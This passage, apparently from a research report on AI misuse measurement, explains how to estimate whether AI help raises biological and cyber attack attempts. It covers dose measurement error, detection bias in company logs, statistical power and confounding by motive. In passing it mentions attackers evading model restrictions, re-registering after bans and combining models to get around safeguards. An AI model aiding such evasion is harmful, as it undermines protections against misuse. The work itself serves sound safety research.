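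Keeping the control group's dose of AI at zero is hard because search engines, text editors and programming tools now include AI features. The *LLM Novice Uplift* researchers told the control group to use a search tab without AI summaries, which kept their dose low but made their tools less like what people normally use. Either choice of control is valid, but the choice changes what the study measures. Leaving the AI in the control group's ordinary tools measures the effect of extra help, while removing it comes closer to measuring the effect of AI as a whole. Paskov and colleagues say researchers need to state which comparison they are making.

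Some people in the control group may also cheat by using AI. One of the experts contrasted uplift studies with drug trials, where the control group probably can't get the drug on their own. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 40%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate would then be 16%, and the measured effect would shrink from 30 percentage points to 24.

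Researchers can monitor the control participants, give them restricted laptops, or let them admit afterwards, without penalty, that they broke the rules. Paying for good results makes the task more realistic, but it gives the control participants a reason to cheat. The *LLM Novice Uplift* study paid most participants on its written tasks by the hour and logged every use of its own platform, but its researchers could not rule out that people had used other models elsewhere.

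The user's skill with AI also affects the treatment. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use the model. The model and the number of prompts could be the same both times. A trial of beginners may therefore underestimate what practised attackers can get from the same model, and its results may go out of date as the public gains experience. If one group happens to have more skilled users, the comparison becomes unfair. The experts suggested measuring AI skill at recruitment, balancing it between groups when randomising, or training everybody beforehand. Training makes the dose more uniform, but the results then apply to people with that training.

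### Help that leaves no central record

Outside a trial, a person can spread requests across several companies. Suppose one person sends 50 prompts to each of four companies and another sends 100 to just one. The first person sends twice as many prompts in total but looks like the lighter user, because each company has a record of only 50. Companies could combine their logs, but they would have to work out which accounts belong to the same person, who may have used different names. *LLM Novice Uplift* gave participants several models because real users can compare answers between them and attackers might combine models to get around the safeguards of each.

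Use of open-weight models is harder to track because anyone with suitable hardware can download the published parameters and run the model privately. A download record shows at most that somebody obtained a copy. It does not show how many prompts followed, who else received the files or whether anyone removed the safeguards. A person who moves from a commercial service to a private copy may appear to have stopped using AI just as their use increases.

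Agent attacks leave records in even more places. The security firm Irregular argues in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that such an intrusion becomes visible in how behaviour correlates across time, systems and organisations. The model's supplier might have the token count, while the victim has evidence of what the agent did. Irregular recommends that vendors, large businesses and governments share more information about unusual patterns, which would also help measure the dose.

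### How errors change the curve

All these gaps put errors into the measured dose. Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give a formula for the simplest case:

observed slope = true slope × (variance of true dose ÷ variance of measured dose)

Variance measures how widely values are spread. In this case, the variance of the measured dose is the variance of the true dose plus the variance of the errors. If both are 100, the measured dose has a variance of 200 and the observed slope is half the true one. If ten extra hours of AI help really add 4 successes per 100 people, the tester would find only 2. This flattening, called attenuation, occurs because the people with the highest recorded doses include many whose records are too high. Their true doses are closer to the average, and so are their results.

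The formula assumes a single dose with a straight-line relationship to the outcome. It also assumes that the errors average zero, have the same spread at every dose, and are unrelated to both the true dose and the outcome. Records of AI use are likely to violate several of these assumptions. Unlogged use can only make a record too low, so the errors don't average zero. Heavy users may also have more unlogged use.

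Assuming a straight line is also doubtful, for the reasons given in the previous section. Keogh and White (2014) note in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* that random error makes a curved relationship look straighter, so a sharp threshold in AI help could look like a steady gradient. Morgan and colleagues warn that errors in several predictors can make some of the slopes too steep, so putting all five dose measures into one regression would not be a safe solution.

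When the assumptions hold, researchers can multiply the slope by a correction factor, which they estimate by measuring some people twice and seeing how much the readings differ. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, the factor was about 1.55 for a single reading of systolic blood pressure but only 1.05 for body weight. If errors had halved the slope, the correct factor would be 2, and Morgan and colleagues calculate that researchers would need repeat measurements on 216 people to estimate it to within 20%.

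If a tester measures a person's AI use in two separate weeks and the person uses a private model in both, the two measurements will agree but both will be wrong. Keogh and White explain that repeated measurements can't reveal how large such a shared error is, so they suggest recalculating the results under a range of assumptions about it.

Benchmark scores have a different kind of error. Everyone who uses the same model gets the same score, but the help they receive varies around it. Cooper and colleagues call this Berkson error, which also occurs when researchers assign a group's average exposure to everyone in it. In a straight-line model, it makes the slope less precise but does not flatten it, as long as the assigned value is right on average. That condition could easily fail here, because if skilled people tend to choose the strongest models, the difference in help between models will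 be larger than the scores suggest.

Errors in measuring AI help are most dangerous when they differ between attackers and other people. Keogh and White call this differential error and say that it can bias a result in either direction. *Writing a discussion section* gives the example of people with lung cancer who over-report symptoms of depression, perhaps to express a need for care, which can exaggerate the link between lung cancer and depression. An arrested attacker might likewise exaggerate how much a chatbot had helped.

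A false gradient can appear even when nobody has falsified the records. The invented population below has 20 attackers and 2,000 other people. Exactly half of each group are heavy AI users, so AI use is unrelated to attacks.

| How investigators measure AI use | Attack rate among recorded heavy users | Attack rate among recorded light users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly for everyone | 10 of 1,010 (1.0%) | 10 of 1,010 (1.0%) | 1.0 |
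| Perfectly for attackers, but missing half the heavy users among others | 10 of 510 (2.0%) | 10 of 1,510 (0.7%) | 3.0 |
| Perfectly for others, but missing half the heavy users among attackers | 5 of 1,005 (0.5%) | 15 of 1,015 (1.5%) | 0.3 |

The result in the second row could occur if police searched every attacker's devices but relied on one company's logs for everyone else. The result in the third row could occur if attackers hid their use by running private models. Collecting more data of the same kind would make either false result look more certain.

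Finding attackers through a company's logs would create a similar imbalance, since every attacker found that way has a recorded dose. The best protection is to measure everyone's AI use the same way, before anybody knows who will attack. That would prevent the error in the second row, but not the one in the third if the attackers hid their use from the start.

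## Counting biological and cyber attempts

After measuring AI help, testers need to count what people did with it. People who plan attacks usually hide them, and each set of records covers only some attacks, so testers should decide what counts as an attempt before they open any records.

### Where an attempt begins

An attack often has four stages. Someone asks questions, makes a plan, acquires what the plan requires, and attacks. The last column of the table gives one workable rule for which stages to count.

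| Stage | Biological example | Cyber example | Is it an attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Asking a chatbot about a toxin | Asking a chatbot how a type of malware works | No |
| Plan | Choosing an agent and a target | Choosing victims and a way into their systems | No |
| Acquisition | Obtaining a harmful agent or trying to make one | Writing malware or buying stolen passwords | In biology, yes, if there is evidence of intent to harm; in cyber, no |
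| Attack | Releasing or sending the agent | Sending a fraudulent message to a target or trying to enter its systems | Yes |

Testers must exclude queries from the count of attempts because a query to a model is also part of the dose of AI assistance. Otherwise, the heaviest users of AI would have the most attempts by definition. Counting plans that people write with a model's help would cause the same problem.

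Acquisition counts as an attempt in biology but not in cyber security. Few people get as far as releasing a biological agent, so counting only attacks would yield almost no cases. Cyber attacks on real targets are common enough to count without including earlier stages, and legitimate security testers also write code that looks malicious. Because the two counts start at different stages, comparing their totals would be misleading.

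Real cases are often hard to classify. Phillips (2026), in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, reports that a federal grand jury indicted a man for possessing ricin. The indictment alone does not show that he planned to attack anyone, so a careful tester would list the case separately until more evidence emerged. In another Ohio case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, a man who threatened public officials sent nearly 50 letters containing a white powder that he sometimes called ricin. If the powder was harmless, the letters were threats, not biological attempts. If it was ricin, the tester would have to decide whether to count one attempt or nearly 50.

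The same question comes up in cyber security. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal hacking group, broke into one software provider and took data from roughly 200 of its customers. Testers could count this as about 200 attacks, one per victim, or as a single campaign, meaning a series of actions by one person or group towards one goal. The campaign is usually the better unit for counting attempts, and testers can record the number of victims separately as a measure of harm.

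### Records of plots and attacks

The longest-running biological count in the sources here covers only ricin. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an assessment by an Indian research institute that lists more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, or a little under one a year. None caused mass casualties, because the people involved generally produced crude, impure material. The count leaves out undiscovered plots. It also combines plots with incidents, so some entries might not qualify as attempts under the rule above.

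Alexe also describes a case from November 2025, when police in the Indian state of Gujarat disrupted an alleged plot by a doctor and two accomplices to poison water supplies and food with ricin. The doctor had reportedly used search engines and at least one public chatbot to look up materials and suppliers. Investigators concluded that he had not isolated the toxin, but the case counts as an attempt because he had tried to make it. It does not show that the chatbot contributed anything, since he was searching for similar information elsewhere.

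Terrorist plots involving AI are becoming more common, according to *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025). But their number can rise even if the total number of plots doesn't. Suppose there are 20 plots every year and plotters are as likely as everyone else to use chatbots. If the share of people who use chatbots grows from 10% to 50%, the number of plots involving a chatbot will grow from 2 to 10 while the total stays at 20. Terrorists have adopted general-purpose technology before. An article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) describes how terrorist networks used the digital technologies of the 1990s, and later social media and smartphones, to extend their reach.

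The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection of harms and near misses involving AI. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reports that it had gathered more than 1,200 incidents since November 2020. It has the same limitation, because every entry involves an AI or other algorithmic system, which leaves no attacks at a dose of zero to compare with the rest. It also depends on journalists, so it over-represents cases that attract attention. The unit of counting varies too, since some entries describe one event and others combine several related ones.

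Testers also need to remove entries from outside the two fields. One incident in the database is the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in which someone allegedly used a chatbot to research explosives. The bomb killed one person (*Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing*, The New York Times, 2025). The bombing was neither a biological nor a cyber attempt, though it may be important evidence about AI and violence.

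### What AI companies can count

AI companies have records that journalists and police usually lack. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) suggests that anyone studying observed misuse should ask what people used a system for, who they were and how often it happened. Company reports can provide a lot of detail about particular uses and some about the people involved, but they are much less useful for establishing how often misuse happens.

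Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes notable and novel cases, which Anthropic says are not typical of misuse. Five involve biology, including research on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and on adapting bird flu to mammals. The people involved were working scientists who evaded restrictions on where they could use the models. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, and without evidence of intent, none of the five cases counts as an attempt.

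Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for both good and harm. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN article by McPhillips, described all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity. A reader relying on the article could therefore count 35 suspicious cases in a month, but Anthropic's account supports a smaller number and gives no count of attempts.

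The company's cyber data are more extensive. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts the company banned, chosen because investigators knew enough about what the users had done. The number of attempts among them depends heavily on how an attempt is defined. Of these users, 560 used the models to develop malware, which may have been only preparation, while 54 used them to move through a network after breaking in.

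Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 of those points depend on how far the model could enable the requested harm and which interface the person used, so the score partly measures the dose. Testers who used the score as the outcome would build a gradient into their data. They would do better to record the help and the effects separately.

The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people using them. Anthropic found one account relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, a banned operator regained access within days and later used accounts with new identities. Hackers also stole an AI access key from a company and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The AI provider's records would show that use under the name of the company whose key was stolen.

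Attackers may also divide their work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of people who appeared to be using several models. If two companies each report the same campaign, adding their totals will count it twice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) adds that these people typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts. OpenAI's reports also cover misuse that would not belong in a count of biological or cyber attempts, such as the two propaganda operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026).

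Google has an additional source because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates breaches for victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines Mandiant's investigations with evidence from Google's Gemini models and the group's own research. Victims can hire Mandiant regardless of which model the attacker used, so its cases depend less on the use of Google's products. They still exclude victims who hired someone else or never noticed a breach, and investigators may have to infer the attacker's use of AI from traces.

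The November 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's report covers misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools. According to CyberInsider, an earlier edition described a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in less than six hours. That case is strong evidence of what attackers can do with AI, but it does not show how many other operations took place.

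To calculate an attack rate, testers need the number of people at each dose, including those who attacked nobody. None of these reports from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google appears to provide it. A company might find 30 attackers among its heavy users and 10 among its light users. The heavy users' attack rate would be three times as high if the groups were the same size, but the rates would be equal if there were three times as many heavy users as light users.

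### Why heavy users are easier to catch

A denominator would not solve the problem of ascertainment, the process by which investigators find and count cases. A company can detect misuse of its own model only when someone uses it, and each suspicious prompt gives it another chance to notice. If every such prompt has the same independent chance q of exposing an attacker, then after n prompts:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

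The invented example below sets q at 2%. Each group of 10,000 people makes 20 attempts, so the true rate is the same at every dose.

| Suspicious prompts per attacker | True attempts | Chance of detection | Expected detected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 50 | 20 | 64% | 12.7 |
| 200 | 20 | 98% | 19.6 |

The detected attempts rise steeply and then level off, although AI has no effect on the number of attempts. A tester who had predicted a saturating curve would find one in the company's data.

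If the company knew its chance of detecting misuse at each dose, it could divide the detected attempts by that chance to estimate the true number. It could measure the chance by having testers stage misuse with different numbers of prompts and recording what share of the staged attempts it caught at each number. Goldstein and Sastry noted in 2024 that no third party had verified whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. Even a perfect correction would miss attempts by people who never used the model, because the company would detect none of them. To count those attempts, researchers need records from victims or the police.

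More capable users can also be harder to detect. Anthropic says that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated people, while more skilled people make requests that look beneficial. If skilled attackers use AI more heavily and hide it better, the gradient among detected cases could be weaker than the real one, or even reversed. Bans could have a similar effect by stopping people before they become heavy users.

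Changes in detection over time can also create a false trend. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least medium risk grew from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Detection could explain the whole change only if these accounts became about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk accounts, as they were before. It is unclear whether that happened, but staged tests of detection could check this kind of figure.

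### How many attempts a test needs

Even perfect records may contain too few attempts to be informative. Suppose researchers observe two groups of equal size for the same length of time, and one group receives a higher dose of AI help. They want an 80% chance (called the test's power) of detecting a doubled rate of attempts, using a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false positive.

If the dose has no effect, each attempt is equally likely to come from either group. If the higher dose doubles the rate, each attempt has a two-thirds chance of coming from the high-dose group. The researchers therefore have the same task as someone trying to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads two-thirds of the time. The usual approximation for the number of tosses is:

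N = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is 1/2 and p₁ is 2/3. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-positive rate and the 80% power. Substituting them gives:

N = [1.645 × 0.500 + 0.842 × 0.471]² ÷ (1/6)² ≈ 54

If the rate in the high-dose group is double the rate in the low-dose group, the researchers should expect 18 of these attempts in the low-dose group and 36 in the high-dose group. The total of 54 is slightly optimistic, because an exact test on that many attempts has a power of about 77%.

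The result depends on the number of attempts rather than the number of people. Observing ten million people will not help much if they make only one attempt a year between them. The table applies the same formula to effects of different sizes. The last two columns show how long the researchers would have to wait if the low-dose group made one attempt a year, as might happen in biology, or 300 cyber intrusions a month.

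| True ratio of rates | Expected events, low dose | Expected events, high dose | Wait at 1 a year | Wait at 300 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 339 | 407 | 339 years | 34 days |
| 1.5 | 61 | 92 | 61 years | 6 days |
| 2 | 18 | 36 | 18 years | 2 days |
| 3 | 6 | 17 | 6 years | Less than a day |

At one attempt a year, detecting a doubling would take 18 years if both groups were observed at the same time. Comparing the years before and after a new model's release would take 36 years, and the model would be obsolete long before then. If investigators found only a third of the attempts in each group, the simultaneous comparison would take 54 years instead of 18.

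Five years of observation would produce about 15 attempts if the high dose doubled the rate. The difference would be statistically significant only if at least 12 of them came from the high-dose group, and the chance of that is about 21%. A null result would therefore be weak evidence that AI had not doubled the number of biological attempts. Researchers could get more events by counting earlier stages, such as plans, but they would be studying a less serious outcome and would have to exclude plans they found through AI logs.

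The calculation assumes that events occur independently, but one hacking campaign can produce many intrusions, so sample size can still be a problem with 300 intrusions a month. If every campaign hit ten organisations, the researchers would need ten times as many intrusions: 180 at the low dose and 360 at the high dose, from 18 and 36 campaigns. They would need even more if a few very large campaigns caused most of the intrusions.

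Large numbers also make small biases look significant. About a month of data at this rate is enough to detect either a 20% increase in intrusions or a 20% improvement in the reporting of intrusions among heavy AI users, and the researchers could not tell from a low p-value which one they had found.

### When defenders prevent the harm

A count of harm can also stay flat while attackers become more capable. For example, AI might help security researchers find a critical flaw in software that runs on most websites, and the developers might release an emergency fix. If news of the flaw leaks, attackers with AI can try to exploit it before every site has installed the fix.

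If investigators record few break-ins, they can't conclude that AI would have been little help to attackers. A fix may have arrived in time, or site owners may have restricted access until they had installed it. Attackers may have been slow to act, or victims may not yet have noticed the break-ins.

Better defences can offset an increase in attempts, so that the number of successful attacks stays the same. Suppose AI help triples the number of attacks on websites from 1,000 to 3,000, while emergency fixes reduce the share of vulnerable sites from 60% to 20%. If attackers choose sites at random and every attack on a vulnerable site succeeds, 600 attacks succeed both before and after. A tester who counted only successful attacks would find no gradient, even though attempts had tripled.

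Decoy servers, which researchers deliberately leave vulnerable, help separate attempts from successes because they stay open to attack when real websites install fixes. They also record attackers regardless of which AI model they used, if any, so they are a useful check on the AI companies' figures, although they don't show how much AI help an attacker received.

### Linking AI use to intrusions

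AI companies currently hold most of the information about the dose, while victims and security firms hold most of it about the outcome. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend that AI developers and teams that track cyber threats build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. For example, if a security firm traced an intrusion to a group, an AI company might be able to find the group's accounts and work out how much help the group had received.

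If such a database held only intrusions with known AI misuse, it would repeat the main weakness of the AI Incident Database. To test for a gradient, it would also need intrusions that investigators had examined without finding any AI use, and accounts whose owners had attacked nobody. The companies could share a random sample of ordinary accounts instead of records on every customer, but they would still have to protect the privacy of the customers sampled.

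## Confounding by motivated users

Even if companies built such a database, and it recorded every user's dose and every attempt without error, motive could still confound the results.

### A gradient produced by intent alone

A hypothetical population of one million AI users shows how large this distortion can be. Of these, 999,000 are ordinary users who never attempt harm. The other 1,000 are motivated users, who tend to use AI more, and 1% of them attempt harm regardless of how much AI help they get.

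| AI use | Ordinary users | Motivated users | Attempts | Attempts per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 699,300 (70%) | 100 (10%) | 1 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 249,750 (25%) | 300 (30%) | 3 | 12 |
| High | 49,950 (5%) | 600 (60%) | 6 | 119 |

Taking AI away from everyone would not prevent any of the ten attempts, even though heavy users attempt harm at 83 times the rate of light users. In Hill's data, the heaviest smokers died of lung cancer at 32 times the rate of non-smokers, so a tester who judged by steepness alone would find stronger evidence that AI causes misuse than that smoking causes lung cancer.

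A significance test would rule out luck, but it would not rule out the possibility that people already motivated to attack also use AI more heavily. If AI use were unrelated to who attacks, there would be about a 3 in a million chance that six or more of the ten attempts would come from the 5% of people who use AI heavily.

The solution in this example is to stratify, which means comparing people who have the same motive. Among motivated users, 1 of 100 light users, 3 of 300 medium users and 6 of 600 heavy users make an attempt, which is 1% in each group. Among ordinary users the rate is zero at every level of use, so the gradient vanishes. If heavy use doubled the rate among motivated users, stratifying would reveal that too, because their rate would be 2% at the high dose and 1% at the others. The unstratified ratio would be 166, which is the true effect multiplied by the distortion.

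Stratifying works this well only because the example gives everyone's exact motive. Real investigators would have to infer it, perhaps from criminal records or the wording of prompts. A screening test that flagged 80% of motivated users and only 0.1% of ordinary ones would be remarkably accurate for a test of intent. Even with that test, flagged heavy users would have about 9 times the attempt rate of flagged light users, and among unflagged users the ratio would be 84. Motivated users are so rare that even this small error rate would put about 700 ordinary people among the flagged light users, along with 80 motivated ones. The flagged heavy users would include 480 motivated people and about 50 ordinary ones.

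### Fisher's common cause and Cornfield's reply

Smoking researchers had a similar argument in the 1950s. *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959) proposed two other explanations for the link between cigarettes and lung cancer. An early stage of the disease might make people want to smoke, or a person's genes might influence both smoking and cancer.

Both ideas have counterparts in AI misuse. Someone who has already begun an attack may turn to a chatbot for help, in which case the attempt increases the dose. Testers can reduce this problem by counting only the AI use that came before the attempt, if they can establish when the attempt began. Intent is the counterpart to Fisher's genes, because it can lead a person both to use AI and to attack.

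Fisher supported his theory with data on twins. Among 51 pairs of identical twins, 12 had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. When a critic suggested that identical twins might copy each other, Fisher cited 27 identical pairs who had grown up apart, of which only 4 differed. This was reasonable evidence that genes affect smoking, but it did not show that the same genes cause lung cancer.

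Fisher called the higher risk among heavy smokers "only reiteration of the main association", because any theory that explained why smokers had more cancer could be expected to explain the gradient too. The invented population partly supports him, because a hidden factor that becomes more common as the dose rises is enough to produce a gradient.

In 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, replied that a common cause would have to be implausibly strong. Call the hidden factor X, and suppose that smoking has no effect on cancer. The observed risk ratio between smokers and non-smokers would then be:

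risk ratio = (p₁k + 1 − p₁) ÷ (p₀k + 1 − p₀)

Here p₁ is the share of smokers who have X, p₀ is the share of non-smokers who have it, and k is the factor by which X multiplies the risk of cancer. However large k is, the result can't exceed p₁ ÷ p₀. So if X explains the whole difference in cancer rates, it must be at least as unevenly distributed between smokers and non-smokers as cancer is.

Schield (1999), in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, quotes the original illustration. If smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers only because they produce a "hormone X", then producers of the hormone must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Fisher never replied to this argument. Schield contrasts the required ninefold difference with the roughly twofold difference in Fisher's twin data, though he acknowledges that the twin data measured something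 else.

The condition is especially demanding for heavy smokers. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) gives their risk ratio as about 60. Even if every heavy smoker had X, no more than 1.7% of non-smokers could have it for the condition to hold. Cornfield and colleagues argued that nobody had suggested such a factor and that finding one was very unlikely. In a commentary quoted by Schield, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke cautions that this does not prove there is no such factor, only that it is difficult to think of a likely one.

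### Why the reply is weaker for AI misuse

With AI misuse, motive is an easy confounder to think of. Cornfield's condition still applies, since it is a mathematical result, but motive can satisfy it. In the invented population, 0.014% of light users and 1.19% of heavy users are motivated, which is an 83-fold difference, even though almost 99% of the heavy users are ordinary people. A factor's prevalence cannot exceed 100% in any group, but when the factor is this rare, that limit hardly restricts the ratio between groups.

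Schield prefers a version of the condition based on differences, in which the hidden factor must raise the risk by at least as many percentage points as the exposure appears to. This version rules out even less here, because heavy users make only 117 more attempts per million than light users, while motivated users make 10,000 more per million than ordinary users.

Motive is also nearly necessary for misuse. Everyone who makes an attempt must intend harm by then, although some people may form the intention only after using AI. By contrast, people can develop lung cancer without having a gene that encourages smoking. To show how much this difference matters, the next table keeps the same million people but lets some ordinary users attack at a rate that does not depend on AI.

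| Attempts per million ordinary users | Observed ratio, heavy to light users |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83 |
| 1 | 49 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 100 | 2.1 |

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) points out that a rare confounder usually distorts a result less than a common one, as in the bottom row. But a rare motive to cause harm can still badly distort the result when hardly anyone without it attempts harm, so testers need at least a rough estimate of how many attackers had no harmful intent before they used AI.

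The argument that defeated Fisher's theory is also harder to use here. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, epidemiologists rejected the theory in the 1950s mainly because of trends over time. Lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, while genes change far more slowly. Fisher had answered that the trend and the differences between smokers and non-smokers could have separate causes. Sceptics about AI's role hardly need that answer, because a war or a rise in ransom payments can create many new attackers within months. A change in motives could therefore plausibly explain an increase in attempts after a powerful model is released.

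In 1996, researchers studied pairs of identical twins in which only one twin smoked, and found more lung cancer among the smokers. The nearest equivalent for AI might be to compare members of the same criminal group who use it to different extents. Their motives would be more alike than those of strangers, but the member who uses AI most might still be the most determined or the least skilled.

### Hidden and reversed gradients

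Skill can distort the curve in the opposite direction from motive. Capable attackers may need little help, so they may have a low dose but a high rate of attempts. In the next invented example, all 1,000 people are motivated, and heavy AI use doubles the rate of attempts among both the skilled and the unskilled.

| Group | Attempts with low AI use | Attempts with high AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 32 of 400 (8%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |
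| Unskilled | 1 of 100 (1%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| Everyone | 33 of 500 (6.6%) | 24 of 500 (4.8%) |

A tester who saw only the bottom row would conclude that AI reduces attempts. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Schield mentions a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley. The graduate school as a whole rejected women more often than men, while individual departments rejected men more often. Women had applied more often to departments with high rejection rates.

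A reader can't tell from the figures alone which rows to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* describes how researchers analyse these cases with causal diagrams, which show what affects what. If people had their skills before they used AI, the tester should compare users with non-users at the same skill level. If AI taught them those skills, separating people by skill would hide part of AI's effect. The same problem arises in hacking contests where teams choose whether to use AI.

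Refusals and bans can also flatten a gradient, because they cut short the heaviest malicious use. Suppose that, in the population of a million, the AI company bans 80% of the 600 motivated heavy users after a few prompts, so they count as light users. If they still attempt harm at a rate of 1%, the ratio between heavy and light users falls from 83 to 2.9. If the company bans 95% of them, the ratio reverses, with 6.0 attempts per million heavy users and 9.6 per million light users. In this example, the bans prevented no attempts and AI had no effect at any stage. Companies could detect this distortion by recording how much help people requested as well as how much they received.

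Honest heavy users can also hide a gradient. Adding 200,000 security professionals who never attack anyone to the heavy users would reduce the ratio from 83 to 17. Comparing a security firm's staff with the general public would be worse, since the staff might use AI very heavily and make no attempts at all. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes a similar problem in two studies by the American Tobacco Company, which found no increased mortality in its heavy-smoking workforce. The company had compared its workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and did not know which workers smoked. The committee behind the 1964 report dismissed both studies.

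When the outcome is success rather than an attempt, the difficulty of the task is a confounder. People who get stuck ask for more help and are also more likely to fail, just as the patients who take the most medicine are often the sickest. Comparing trial participants by the number of tokens they chose to use has the same problem.

Several of these distortions can affect the same curve. Höfler cites the epidemiologists Rothman and Greenland, who argue that the exposure may cause part of a J-shaped curve while confounding alone causes the rest. With AI, skilled attackers could raise the rate at the lowest dose and motivated novices could raise it at the highest, leaving a dip in the middle.

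A reversed gradient is no more conclusive than a rising one. Fisher noted that lung cancer patients were less likely than other people to inhale cigarette smoke, and he mocked his opponents by saying they should also believe that inhaling was protective. This was a fair objection to anyone who treated the gradient as proof. But a reversal can also come from confounding or bad measurement, so it did not show that cigarettes were harmless.

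### When AI access changes the motive

If AI access increases motive, adjusting for motive removes part of the effect that the tester wants to measure. For example, someone with a grudge may decide to act because a chatbot makes success seem possible, or a beginner's early progress may encourage him to go further. Motive is then a mediator, a step on the path from AI access to misuse.

In a hypothetical lottery, 100,000 people get access to AI and another 100,000 do not. A year later, 300 people in the first group and 100 in the second have harmful intent. If 1% of them make an attempt, there are three attempts with AI and one without, so access has tripled the number of attempts. But a tester who compares only people with harmful intent will find a rate of 1% in both groups and conclude that AI made no difference.

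The error can be even larger if the people AI encouraged are less determined than the rest. Suppose that only 0.5% of the 200 additional people make an attempt. The group with AI then makes two attempts, twice as many as the group without it. Among people with harmful intent, however, the attempt rate is 0.67% with AI and 1% without. Adjusting for intent therefore makes AI appear to prevent a third of attempts, when it has doubled them.

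*COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, warns that matching people on a variable along the causal pathway can introduce this kind of bias. Testers should adjust for the motives people had before they got access. That is difficult when people have already used AI for years and nobody recorded their earlier intentions.

Motive can be both a mediator and a confounder in the same study. A person's intentions in March may result from AI use in February and lead to more AI use in April. Adjusting for those intentions removes some of the effect of February's use, but failing to adjust for them distorts the apparent effect of April's use. Investigators who have measured both motive and AI use repeatedly can address this with inverse probability weighting. It gives more weight to people whose AI use was unusual for someone with their history, so that motive no longer predicts the dose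 in the weighted data. But as *COSMOS-E* notes, weighting assumes that there is no unmeasured confounding, just as ordinary regression does.

Some testers may want to know how much of AI's effect comes from encouraging people and how much from other routes, such as making them more capable. *Causation, mediation and explanation* cautions that errors in classifying a mediator can make the effect that passes through it look too small and the remaining effect look too large. Poor data on intent could therefore lead a company to focus on blocking technical answers when encouragement was the bigger problem.

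### Negative controls

Investigators who can't measure motive well can still look for signs of it. One method is a negative control, a comparison in which the exposure could not have had an effect, so any association must have another source. Shimonovich and colleagues apply this to their example of alcohol and tuberculosis, in which overcrowding is a confounder. Overcrowding can also spread head lice, which drinking does not cause. If drinkers still have more head lice after investigators adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment was probably inadequate, and the association between drinking and tuberculosis is doubtful too.

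*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a real case of confounding in flu research. In a study of older people, those who had received a flu vaccine were less likely to go to hospital, but the association was almost as strong before the flu season began, when the vaccine could hardly have been preventing flu. The vaccinated people were apparently healthier to begin with.

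A tester could use the same idea by examining what AI users did before a model came out. In an invented case, a model's heavy users attack at 80 times the rate of its light users in the year after its release, but records show that the same people already attacked at 40 times the light users' rate the year before. The model can't have caused that earlier difference, so much of the gradient must come from who the heavy users are.

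*Negative controls and how to use them* distinguishes between detecting bias and correcting it. Dividing 80 by 40 to conclude that the model doubled the rate is a correction, and it works only if motive distorted the ratio equally in both years. A person who became an extremist in the second year, for reasons unrelated to AI, would make the model look more harmful than it was.

AI companies could also use the requests that their models refuse as a control. A refused request is some evidence of the person's intentions but gives them little or no help. If attempts rise as steeply with the number of refused requests as with the number of answered ones, motive becomes a more likely explanation than assistance. The comparison is imperfect because models may refuse the most extreme requests, and a person can take a refused request to another model that answers it.

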